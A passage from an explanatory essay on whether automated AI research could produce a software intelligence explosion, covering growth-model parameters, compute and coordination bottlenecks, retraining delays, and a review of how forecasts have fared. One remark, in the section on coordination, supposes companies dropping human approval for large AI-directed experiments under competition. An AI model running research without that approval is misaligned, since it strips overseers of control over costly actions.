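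The growth model predicts a rising price whether or not an explosion is possible. As long as β is above zero, each doubling of software requires more effort than the last to keep the same pace. The effort needed rises by 78% per doubling at r = 1.2 and by 169% at r = 0.7. Garicano and Imas's finding would count decisively against an explosion if it showed that the effort needed more than doubles each time, because an automated workforce on fixed chips would only double with each doubling of software. But company spending can't show this directly, because much of it pays for larger training runs, which improve models even without new ideas.

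*Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the AI newsletter Interconnects, makes the related objection that a company will get more loss and repetition as it applies more agents and compute to a problem. In the model, this means that λ is low or falls as the workforce grows. The essay also draws on the "complexity brake" of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that understanding intelligence gets harder as science advances. This corresponds to a high β. A lower λ and a higher β both reduce r, but the essay doesn't estimate by how much.

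### Where the assumptions differ

The most important difference between Naam and Forethought is the period they describe. Naam asks whether even a fully autonomous loop would keep speeding itself up, but the loop he measures is what his essay calls the "current feedback loop", in which people still do most of the research. Chan and colleagues and both Forethought models estimate what happens once AI does all of it. The loop could therefore be weak now and still become strong when AI takes over the research.

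The growth model can show how much automation matters. Suppose AI does a share f of research and a fixed number of people do the rest, and that each can partly make up for a shortage of the other. In the simplest version, research effort grows in proportion to S^f instead of S. Doublings then get shorter only if f · r is above 1. The share that AI has to do is therefore more than 1/r:

| r | Share of research that AI must do before progress accelerates by itself |
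|---|---|
| 0.7 | Not possible, even at 100% |
| 1.2 | 83% |
| 1.4 | 71% |
| 1.9 | 53% |

According to Anthropic, AI did 26% of the company's research and development by itself in August 2026. With Ho and Whitfill's central values for r, this gives a loop strength of about 0.31 to 0.49, which would have to be two to three times higher to reach the threshold of 1. The estimate is rough, because Anthropic didn't design its measure for this formula and AI also helps with work that people lead. Naam's estimate is lower, at 0.1 to 0.2. Full automation would raise f from 0.26 to 1, which would take the loop past the threshold if Ho and Whitfill's values of r are right.

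A loop that is several times too weak today means that an explosion has not started, but it doesn't rule one out later. The last part of automation is very valuable, because at r = 1.2 a company that had automated 80% of its research would still be slightly below the threshold. If the remaining human work is hard to replace, the company would need to automate an even larger share.

As AI becomes more capable, it can also take over a larger share of research tasks. GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli, models this separately from efficiency, which lets AI do more of the tasks it has already taken over. He finds that with fixed compute and human labour, acceleration can sustain itself only if both capability and efficiency improve fast enough, and that a surplus of one can't make up for a lack of the other. More efficient agents don't help with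 a task that no agent can do. Once agents can do every task, greater capability no longer adds tasks, so the workforce has to grow through efficiency.

Tadepalli estimates that capability is probably improving fast enough for an intelligence explosion, and that efficiency is very close to the borderline. An explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations, while Forethought estimates a chance of about 60% that progress would accelerate after the initial jump. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency is improving accounts for 45% of his uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined. Better measurements of efficiency in leading models would therefore reduce that uncertainty more than any other data.

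Patel responds to the argument from diminishing returns by saying that automated researchers would bring much more effort than any human workforce could. Smith quotes him as saying that AI systems already work at about ten times human speed. In the growth model, this is a good argument for a large initial jump, which can produce years of progress even if r is below 1, as the example with r = 0.7 showed. But the jump leaves r unchanged, so Patel's argument doesn't answer Garicano and Imas on whether the pace would keep rising afterwards.

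The two sides also treat compute differently. Chan and colleagues leave it out of their main calculation, Davidson and Houlden hold it fixed but let labour partly replace it, and Naam expects the compute needed to grow exponentially. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got conflicting answers from two versions of the same economic model, so the historical data don't yet show which treatment is right.

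Most of the missing evidence is inside AI companies. Chan and colleagues want them to report how they divide research spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers, which would let researchers separate the inputs that past estimates of r have mixed together. Ho and Whitfill think experiments would help most. For example, a company could give similar teams different amounts of compute or different numbers of agents and compare their results. This would directly measure the effect of extra labour, but only at the scales the company tested.

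Even a reliable estimate of r would describe only the kind of progress that S measures. Wu and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as doing well on AI research benchmarks, from broad ones that matter across the economy, because AI could improve at the first without improving at the second. The estimates of r for language models come from the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in training. An r above 1 would mean that this compute requirement falls at an accelerating rate, but not necessarily that models learn to do a new job any faster.

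## Would limited computing power, coordination or time stop it?

Better software lets a company run more automated researchers on the same chips, and the growth model assumes that extra researchers always speed up progress. But they would need compute for experiments, and they would have to avoid repeating each other's work and wait for new models to finish training. Any of these limits could prevent an explosion, delay it or cap its size.

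### Why experiments might hold research back

In their 2025 conversation with Patel, Besiroglu and Erdil objected that researchers have to test their ideas, and that past software progress had depended heavily on more compute and larger experiments. Besiroglu said that ordinary software becomes about 30% more efficient a year, improving roughly as fast as hardware. AI software improved at a similar pace until the deep learning era, when both compute and software began to improve much faster. Important ideas also tend to come from laboratories with many chips, and several of those ideas, including the transformer, are ways to use more chips effectively.

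Patel replied that two things can grow together without one causing the other, and that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with much less compute. Erdil answered that this is to be expected if research needs both compute and good thinking, because a laboratory that wastes its chips will fall behind, while a well-led one with very few chips still won't get far.

Patel also cited a survey by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who asked AI researchers how much they would achieve with a thirtieth of their compute. They said about a third as much, which suggests that careful thought can replace many experiments. No one has seen a whole industry lose 97% of its compute, though, and Erdil objected that a single researcher who loses most of their chips still benefits from what others discover with theirs.

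The objection is weaker if AI becomes capable of research very soon. Besiroglu thought a software explosion quite likely if human-level AI arrived by 2027, because developers could reach it that early only through a lot of software progress.

### How a ceiling arises

Economists often describe two inputs that partly replace each other with this formula:

research output = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is compute for experiments, L is research labour, and output is the pace of software progress. All three start at 1. ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution equals 1/(1 − ρ). If ρ is negative, the scarcer input limits how much adding more of the other can raise output.

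Suppose labour grows 100-fold while compute stays fixed. If ρ is −0.5, L^ρ falls to 0.1 and output rises to (0.5 + 0.05)^(−2), or about 3.3. As labour grows without limit, L^ρ approaches zero and output approaches its maximum of 0.5^(−2), or 4. If ρ is −0.2, the maximum is 0.5^(−5), or 32. If ρ is 0, the formula becomes √(KL), which has no maximum.

| Labour | Output at ρ = −0.5 | Output at ρ = −0.2 | Output at ρ = 0 |
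|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 3.3 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 900 times | 3.7 | 10 | 30 |
| A million times | 4.0 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 32 | Unlimited |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, uses this formula to state the objection before answering it. Estimates of ρ from other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would limit the pace to between 2 and 100 times today's. Researchers at Epoch AI had cited an estimate for American manufacturing that implies a ρ of −0.4 and a limit of about six times today's pace. They argued that an explosion would then end before software became ten times as efficient.

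Once research output hits a ceiling, software progress slows, because improvements keep getting harder to find. In the growth model, each doubling of software efficiency then divides the pace by 2^β. If β is 1, a company with unlimited labour whose research output can rise at most fourfold would be back to its old pace after two doublings, and one with a 32-fold ceiling after five. Davidson and Houlden's central values imply a starting β of only about 0.25, which would stretch these figures to 8 and 20 doublings. Twenty doublings would make software about a million times as efficient. The same shortage of compute could therefore prevent an explosion or only cap a very large one, depending on how quickly the easy improvements run out.

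Kokotajlo's survey doesn't determine the value of ρ. If compute and labour have equal weights, the researchers' answer implies a ρ of about 0.45 and no ceiling. But if compute has a weight of a quarter, the same answer fits a ρ of −0.2, with a ceiling of just over 1,000.

### Two readings of the same spending

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research itself. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips and the compute used in training. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over this period. If companies responded by using much more compute per employee, the two inputs are probably easy to substitute for each other.

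When Whitfill and Wu measured research compute directly, they got an elasticity of 2.58. That corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6, so limited compute would not cap progress. When they instead counted how many experiments each company could do at close to the size of the largest training runs, they got an elasticity of −0.10. The formula doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

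An invented example shows how the same data can support both answers. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages, and a company responds by using six times as much compute per employee. This looks like easy substitution, because a modest price change caused a large shift towards compute. Now suppose the largest models also take six times as much compute to train. Each employee still has the same number of large experiments, although each experiment costs three times as much relative to wages. The company has not replaced any experiments with staff despite the higher price, which looks like no substitution.

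If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion is possible when r is high enough. If it is below 1, Whitfill and Wu's model allows an explosion only if improvements get easier to find as software advances. In that case human researchers could cause one without any AI help, which they consider fairly implausible.

Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption strongly affects the second result. If research compute always grows in step with training compute, the number of large experiments a company can run never changes, however much compute each one needs. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. The staff figures also include people who do no research, and much of the wage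 data comes from sources such as job postings.

### Can better software make experiments cheaper?

In reply to the compute objection, Davidson argues that researchers need experiments, and compute is only a means of running them. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can train a model of a given ability with half the compute, so it can run twice as many experiments at that level. Both inputs in the formula then double, so output doubles whatever the value of ρ, and the ceiling disappears because no essential input is fixed.

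This reply fails if researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. A company that spends 1% of its compute on each experiment can run only 100 of them, however efficient its software is. Davidson answers that researchers may be able to predict the results of large experiments from small ones. He also points out that over the past decade, training runs have grown much faster than the world's total AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments has fallen, yet software progress has not slowed. This is good evidence that such experiments haven't been a strict bottleneck. But the number of researchers and smaller experiments grew greatly over the same period and may have made up for the shortage.

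Davidson gives several other reasons to expect a weaker bottleneck than in manufacturing:

- The economic estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by only about a factor of two, while an explosion would change it by factors of thousands or more.
- They measure the effect of more workers, but automated researchers would also get smarter and faster. Eight AI researchers were asked to imagine that every colleague was as good as their company's best, and their median guess was that progress would be six times as fast.
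- Over longer periods, labour and capital replace each other more easily, perhaps because companies reorganise production around whatever is plentiful. Fast-thinking AI might reorganise research in days or weeks.
- Research has several possible routes to better AI, such as improved tools, better data or more careful experimental design, and only one of them has to avoid the bottleneck.

He also finds the ceilings implausible. He thinks a company with trillions of superintelligent researchers would surely make progress more than 10 times as fast, and probably more than 30 times. For example, the researchers could stop failed experiments early and optimise every program the company uses. He therefore estimates that ρ is between −0.2 and 0. His argument rests on intuitions about a workforce nobody has seen, so a sceptic can reasonably accept a low ceiling.

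Davidson concludes that compute would probably not block an explosion in its early stages but might do so later. The table only partly supports this, because with 900 times as much labour, a ρ of −0.2 gives only a third of the pace that a ρ of 0 does. The eightfold initial jump in Davidson and Houlden's central case would also fit a ρ of about −0.25, which limits the speed-up to 16-fold. That would still allow a burst of rapid progress, but leave much less room for the pace to rise afterwards.

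In practice, compute is also growing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for the whole of 2023. In the formula, tripling compute triples the ceiling. If the bottleneck were severe, AI progress would depend on how quickly data centres were built. Progress could still be fast, but it would not be a software explosion.

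### Ideas that need scale, and the role of data

Compute may be needed to benefit from improvements as well as to run the experiments that find them. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI argues that some innovations save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. His main evidence comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time. In training runs of 10¹⁵ operations, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute to reach the same performance. In runs 30 times larger, it needed 26 times less, so its advantage roughly quadrupled through scale alone.

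If the trend continues to 10²³ operations, the total gain exceeds 20,000-fold. Most of it comes from the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. This is a very long extrapolation, since the largest experiments used only 10¹⁸ operations. But other evidence also suggests that some methods need scale. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many software ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". DeepSeek's failure to teach its smaller models to reason fits the same pattern.

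Estimates of r may be too high, in part because some past gains depended on scale. A company with millions of automated researchers but no new chips could not repeat gains that came from scaling up a few old ideas. It would need new ideas that worked well at its existing scale. Ho thinks such ideas are probably hard to find, because otherwise people would have found them already, though he accepts that a very capable AI workforce might do better.

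Ho also makes a point in favour of an explosion, guessing that software now makes training about ten times as efficient each year, while some estimates of r assume only three times. Faster progress for the same effort means a higher r. On balance he considers an explosion less likely than he did before, and puts the chance that software would improve 100,000-fold in a year at something like 15%. Davidson's estimate for a similar gain without new hardware is 10–40%, so their forecasts are closer than their arguments suggest.

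Better data could weaken the compute bottleneck, because developers can improve a dataset without training larger models. The study by Jerry Han and Patel, published by the Dwarkesh Podcast, measured how much data improvements have contributed to pretraining. They took a public model design and a public dataset from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. Switching from the oldest dataset to the newest improved results as much as using 12 times as much compute. Switching from the oldest design to the newest was equivalent to using 3.7 times as much. Measured in doublings of compute, data accounted for about two thirds of the sum of these two gains.

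Changing both together made training about 1.57 times as efficient each year, or 15 times over six years, which is less than the 44 times found by multiplying the separate gains. The experiments were also tiny, using no more than 10¹⁹ operations. Han and Patel warn that small models have little capacity to spare and may benefit more than large ones from carefully chosen text. Much of the benefit of improved designs came from making larger training runs possible, which a comparison of small models can't measure.

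Greenblatt pointed out that automated researchers could do much of this data work by trial and error, training small models on many versions of a dataset and keeping the versions that worked best. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, is more doubtful that trial and error is enough. In *State of play of AI progress* (2025), he describes how a small artificial dataset meant to teach his team's model to follow instructions unexpectedly made it better at mathematics and reasoning too. He calls this a lucky find that researchers could not have reached by steadily improving a score. But a company that could test thousands of datasets would also make more lucky finds.

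If data remains the main source of progress, a shortage of compute is less likely to prevent an explosion. Dependence on data could still limit one, because most of the datasets Han and Patel tested were selected from the same collection of web pages, and there is a limit to how much better a selection can get. They did not test artificial data, which might raise that limit.

### Dividing the work among millions of researchers

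Even with plenty of compute, a company might not be able to use all its automated researchers. Trammell (2026) observes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, but two teams that make the same discovery are worth little more than one team. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the problem into different useful tasks and combine the results. The standard growth model includes diminishing returns to adding researchers, but it still assumes that a large enough workforce could make progress arbitrarily fast.

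Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. However many engineers join the team, they can't do it in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. AI research also has steps that must happen in order. In a training run, some calculations depend on earlier ones, and researchers often need the result of one experiment to design the next. More chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but don't necessarily make any one experiment finish sooner.

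He calls the tools that let more researchers work at once "parallelization technology". In a factory, this might be a simulator that lets engineers test many changes at the same time. In AI research, it includes software that coordinates teams of agents. Whether progress accelerates depends on how fast these tools improve compared with how fast the workforce grows.

At an r of 1.2, for example, maintaining the pace after software doubles takes 1.78 times as many researchers. If the company can make good use of twice as many, progress accelerates as before, and the pace doubles with every five doublings of software. If it can use only 1.9 times as many, the pace doubles with every nine doublings of software. If it can use only 1.78 times as many, the pace stays constant, although automation may already have made progress much faster than it was under human researchers.

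Automated researchers have some advantages in coordination because new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experimental records without years of training. Trammell therefore expects automation to bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. But copies of the same model tend to have the same ideas. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers could try to make agents more varied, which he thinks should eventually be easier with neural networks than with people.

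In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026), Lambert expects AI to become central to building better AI, but thinks friction will make progress closer to linear than exponential. One source of friction is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If 5% of a job has to happen in sequence, doing the rest instantly makes the whole job at most 20 times as fast. Lambert also observes that a researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents, but few people can direct 30 or 40 well, and hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. He expects AI managers to run into the same problem.

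He also wrote that it would be "nearly impossible" to direct 10,000 AI workers at one problem. Six months later, about 10,000 OpenAI agents, with some direction from staff, solved the Navier–Stokes problem. That counts against the strongest version of his claim, but it doesn't show how much of the work was duplicated, or whether 1,000 agents would have taken much longer. Results are also unusually easy to combine in mathematics, because agents can build on a proven lemma without trusting whoever proved it.

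Large groups of agents have had more mixed results in software. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes an experiment in which Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, had a swarm of agents build a web browser from scratch. The browser worked as a proof of concept but was far from polished. Epoch AI expects developers to train future models to start and coordinate as many copies as a task needs, rather than have people assign fixed roles. If so, one of the main limits on today's swarms may be temporary.

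Lambert also objects that agents will do well at improving a single score, whereas he thinks the best researchers make many ideas work together without damaging the rest of the model. He estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1–3% of performance. He also doubts that company leaders will let AI decide how to use billions of dollars' worth of compute. Requiring human approval for large experiments could slow an explosion, but competition might lead companies to drop that requirement.

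Difficulty coordinating seems more likely to delay an explosion than to prevent one, because automated researchers could work on that problem too. It would prevent sustained acceleration only if coordination tools always improved too slowly to keep up with the growing workforce. Trammell proposes testing this by giving groups of different sizes the same problem for a fixed time, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show how quickly the useful size of a group grows. For comparison with people, METR (2026) estimates that each further 1% improvement on the NanoGPT problem costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour.

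### The time it takes to train a new model

Some software improvements, such as better tools, take effect immediately. Others help only after a company trains a new model, which took about three months for a leading model in 2025. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), also by Davidson, examines whether this delay would stop progress from accelerating.

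He starts from a case in which software has to double five times before the pace of software progress doubles, as when r is 1.2 and β is 1. To double the pace of the whole cycle, the company must also halve its training time. It can do this by using one further doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model in half the time, instead of a better model in the same time. The pace of the cycle then doubles with every six doublings of software instead of five.

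Retraining adds only a small delay. If the first doubling of software takes a month, the simple growth model reaches infinity (an impossible result) after 7.7 months without retraining and 9.2 months with it, about 20% later. Retraining matters more in extreme scenarios. If one doubling of software were enough to double the pace of progress, retraining would raise the number needed to two.

This calculation assumes that training times have already been falling as software progress sped up. Davidson also modelled a sudden start, in which AI automates research while training still takes months. The table gives the time until software becomes infinitely good in the model. In reality, this would be the time until software reached some other limit.

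| Doublings of software before the pace doubles | No retraining | First training run lasts 30 days | First training run lasts 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining therefore slows the explosion by a factor of two to three and a half in this model, but never prevents it. The delay could be longer if developers could not shorten training runs as their methods improved, for example because too many of the calculations had to happen in sequence. It could be shorter if much of the progress came from tools and more efficient ways of running models, which don't require a new training run. Davidson thinks the explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless training runs have become much shorter by then or the improvements that don't require retraining are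 large.

### Why growth can't reach infinity

The infinite point comes from assuming that improvement is continuous, with each tiny gain immediately helping to produce the next. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* instead treats improvement as a series of separate rounds. In each round, an AI system produces a better one, which then starts the next round. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

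He proves that ability can grow without limit before some fixed date only if two conditions hold:

1. The lengths of all the rounds, added together, come to a finite total.
2. The gains from all the rounds, added together, have no limit.

Each round adds only a finite amount, so reaching infinity takes infinitely many rounds. If the lengths of the rounds add up to infinity, only finitely many fit before any given date, so ability is still finite then. If the lengths add up to a finite total, all the rounds finish within that time, and if the gains add up without limit, ability will have passed every level.

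If the first round of improvement takes a month and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total time (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on) never exceeds two months, however many rounds there are. But if the rounds take 1 month, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the total grows without limit, even though each round is still shorter than the last. Infinitely many rounds therefore fit into a finite time only if their length approaches zero fast enough. Larger gains can't make up for rounds that shrink too slowly, even if every round improves the system by more than all the previous ones combined.

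In practice, rounds of improvement almost certainly have a minimum length. Ord notes that an agent can rewrite its own supporting software in seconds, while designing a better pretraining process takes months and replacing today's chipmaking technology could take decades. The fastest kinds of improvement affect only a small part of the system and would probably run out of gains unless the slower kinds also advanced.

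A minimum length for each round of improvement rules out infinite growth but not an explosion. If the first doubling takes a month, r is 1.2, and each round doubles the efficiency of software but takes at least a week, the one-week minimum would begin to matter after about six months and eleven doublings. Efficiency could then continue to double every week until software ran out of room to improve or hit another bottleneck. Ord describes a similar path, in which progress accelerates as AI shortens the rounds, continues at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally levels off. He warns that even a steady pace of ten times the human one would bring a decade of progress every year.

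The result also means that if a company's growth rate rises from 10% a month to 20% and then 30%, those measurements don't show whether progress will keep accelerating. Ord suggests that companies report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, because those times would show how much further the loop could speed up.

Some measures of AI progress could reach infinity without AI becoming general. A model that never failed at the kinds of task METR uses would have an infinite time horizon, but it might still be unable to learn a new job. Even unlimited efficiency might not help current training methods in fields where nothing can reliably score the results.

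## How have the forecasts on each side held up?

Nobody can score a forecast of an intelligence explosion yet, but people on both sides also made predictions whose dates have passed. Erdil and Besiroglu made several in their April 2025 conversation with Patel. The same month, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress.

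### The sceptics' claims of April 2025

Erdil told Patel that he expected AI to be able to replace a remote worker "around 2045", by which he meant doing "literally everything" people can do remotely. Besiroglu's date was about five years earlier. Nobody will be able to score either date for many years, but some of their reasons are easier to check.

**Booking a flight.** Erdil said that AI systems "can't even book a flight properly" and thought they would probably manage it by the end of 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo note in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025 with an animation of it booking a trip on Expedia. A company's own demonstration doesn't show how often the agent succeeded, but Erdil seems to have been right. The result doesn't favour either side, because *AI 2027* also forecast that such agents would appear in mid-2025 and struggle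 to find users.

Besiroglu said that big new abilities had arrived "once every three years or so", or once per thousandfold increase in training compute. AI agents can now complete software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day, only two years after the first reasoning model. If that counts as the next ability, it came early and needed far less compute than his rule implies. If training compute tripled each year, it would have grown only about sixfold between April 2025 and December 2026. But Besiroglu wanted agency that works "very broadly", not just in particular software environments. By that standard the next ability hasn't arrived, and his rule doesn't predict it until about 2027.

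**Finishing an unfamiliar game.** Besiroglu said it would be "a substantial update" if an AI finished a game too new to have any guides. GPT-6 Astra came close in September 2026. It finished *Portal* in 24 hours, using $571 worth of tokens, according to *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* (Tom's Hardware). However, *Portal* dates from 2007, and many guides to it are online.

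The other system, Lumine 2, learned from more than 10,000 hours of play across 134 games. In *Lumine 2*, Zou (2026) reports that it completed the main story of an expansion to *Cyberpunk 2077* that it had never seen, though it had trained on the original game, which has the same controls and much the same rules. In games that were entirely new to it, such as *Phantom Blade Zero*, it made hours of progress but did not reach the end. Zou attributes its recurring failures mainly to poor memory and difficulty learning from recent experience, and no longer to trouble controlling the game. Besiroglu's test therefore remains unmet after 20 months, and the remaining difficulty is close to the one he described.

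Erdil asked whether a reasoning model had ever "come up with a math concept that even seems slightly interesting" to a mathematician, and said he had never seen one. He also found it remarkable that models with so much knowledge had not noticed useful similarities between fields. Patel objected at the time that reasoning models had existed for only six months. Erdil's remarks described the models of April 2025 and weren't forecasts. His remark about similarities between fields was out of date by 20 May 2026, when OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture with tools from a distant branch of mathematics. Whether a model has come up with an interesting concept is still arguable, since the famous results of 2026 settled old questions and did not clearly introduce new concepts.

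Besiroglu said that $100 billion in revenue for OpenAI would not change his mind much, but $500 billion would. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic reached a rate of $100 billion a year in July 2026. OpenAI alone was therefore still below $100 billion.

Patel thought revenue distinguished language models from AlphaZero, which was never going to earn $100 billion. Erdil replied that people pay trillions of dollars for oil. Revenue shows that a system is useful to many customers, which AlphaZero was not, but those customers might all use it for the same few kinds of work.

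AI revenue has grown faster than Erdil expected in two successive forecasts. In a 2025 podcast, Erdil and Barnett reviewed forecasts that Erdil had made in November 2023. He had been too pessimistic about mathematics, but he considered his error about revenue more informative. He had expected leading companies to take about ten years to reach revenue of $30–100 billion a year, and by 2025 he thought they would reach it in 2028 or 2029. By September 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year.

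### *AI 2027* and older predictions of automation

*AI 2027* describes AI going from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo have graded its figures for the period before that, and Todd provides the comparison for 2026.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| A leading AI company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
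| OpenAI's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |

Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded in February 2026 that progress on such measures had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They were grading their own work, but they rejected a more favorable way of averaging that would have given 75%. At 65% of the pace, the 21 months from publication to the start of 2027 become 32, and the 33 months to the end of 2027 become 51. The scenario's takeoff would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the estimated pace to 70–90% in August 2026 (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

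Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, writes that progress outpaced even the forecasts of people who expected it to be fast. That is true of mathematics and revenue, but *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred on most of what its authors measured.

Some older forecasts of automation were badly wrong. Besiroglu told Patel that in 2017 a person who is now very senior at Anthropic advised people not to start a PhD, because AI would automate everyone's work before they finished. The story is second-hand and Besiroglu did not name the person, so it is weak evidence of what people in the field believed.

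In a better-documented case, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) marks this as a miss, and Hinton has admitted that he was wrong, according to *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (Bolt, 2026). Erdil attributes such errors to people mistaking one task for a whole job. Booking flights, for example, takes up only a small part of a travel agent's time.

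By August 2026, five of the ledger's twelve forecasts had been settled, and four of those had failed. The ledger covers the most prominent public predictions, so it probably includes a disproportionate number of reckless ones. It also counts near misses as failures. One of the four was the prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. Claude was writing more than 80% of the code at Anthropic by May 2026, so for that one company his forecast was off by much less than Hinton's.

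### Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and had argued in March 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, compared forecasts from several groups with what happened over the following 18 months. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

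| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics with known answers | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
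| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts on the first two questions were more optimistic than those of most forecasters, but still far too low. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between answering hard test questions and having new insights.

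Forecasters have also overestimated progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that forecasters in a separate survey expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the best result was 81%. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now. This fits Erdil's view that automating mathematics alone does little for the economy because it is one input among hundreds.

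Todd thinks his early forecasts were too low mainly because AI had started improving faster in 2024 and he did not know whether that would last. He often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, and progress stayed on the new one. If other forecasters did the same, many of the misses in the table share one cause and should not count as separate evidence.

### Where people stand now

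Jane Street, a trading firm, hosted a debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson in 2011. It planned another for October 2026 with Erdil, Kokotajlo, Ryan Greenblatt and Jaime Sevilla, according to a notice published with Patel's *Noam Brown* (2026). Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, gave his own estimate in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026) on 16 November. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, and Kokotajlo set out their current views in a conversation that Patel published on 27 November.

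| Person | Forecast in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ege Erdil | About 20% for an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029; full automation by 2040 (median) |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Over 50% for the same explosion, with superintelligence most likely in 2027 |
| Paul Christiano | About 1 in 3 for superintelligence within a year, if developers do not slow down |
| Dwarkesh Patel | Superintelligence by 2030, possibly as early as 2027 |

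Erdil estimated "10–20%" over three years, so the table's figure is the top of his range. He and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about what happens if the supply of compute and real-world data is fixed. Kokotajlo thinks AI will probably automate AI research fully in 2027. He expects progress to accelerate a great deal after that, and weaknesses such as slow learning to disappear soon. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to be confident that this feedback would continue through many tenfold improvements.

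Since April 2025, his median for full automation has moved from about 2045 to 2040, assuming he means roughly the same thing by "full automation" both times. Because time has also passed, the remaining wait has dropped by more than five years, from 20 to about 13.

Patel has moved further. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was "at least the better part of a decade" away. He credits the change largely to models' progress in mathematics. Two years earlier he had asked Amodei why models that knew so much did not connect ideas from different fields, a failure that Erdil also found striking. Models have since begun making such connections in mathematics, and he expects the same in AI research. The evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI also influenced him.

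Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved later and then earlier. By January 2026, his median date for an "automated coder" had slipped to late 2029. An automated coder is AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought his median forward to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027.

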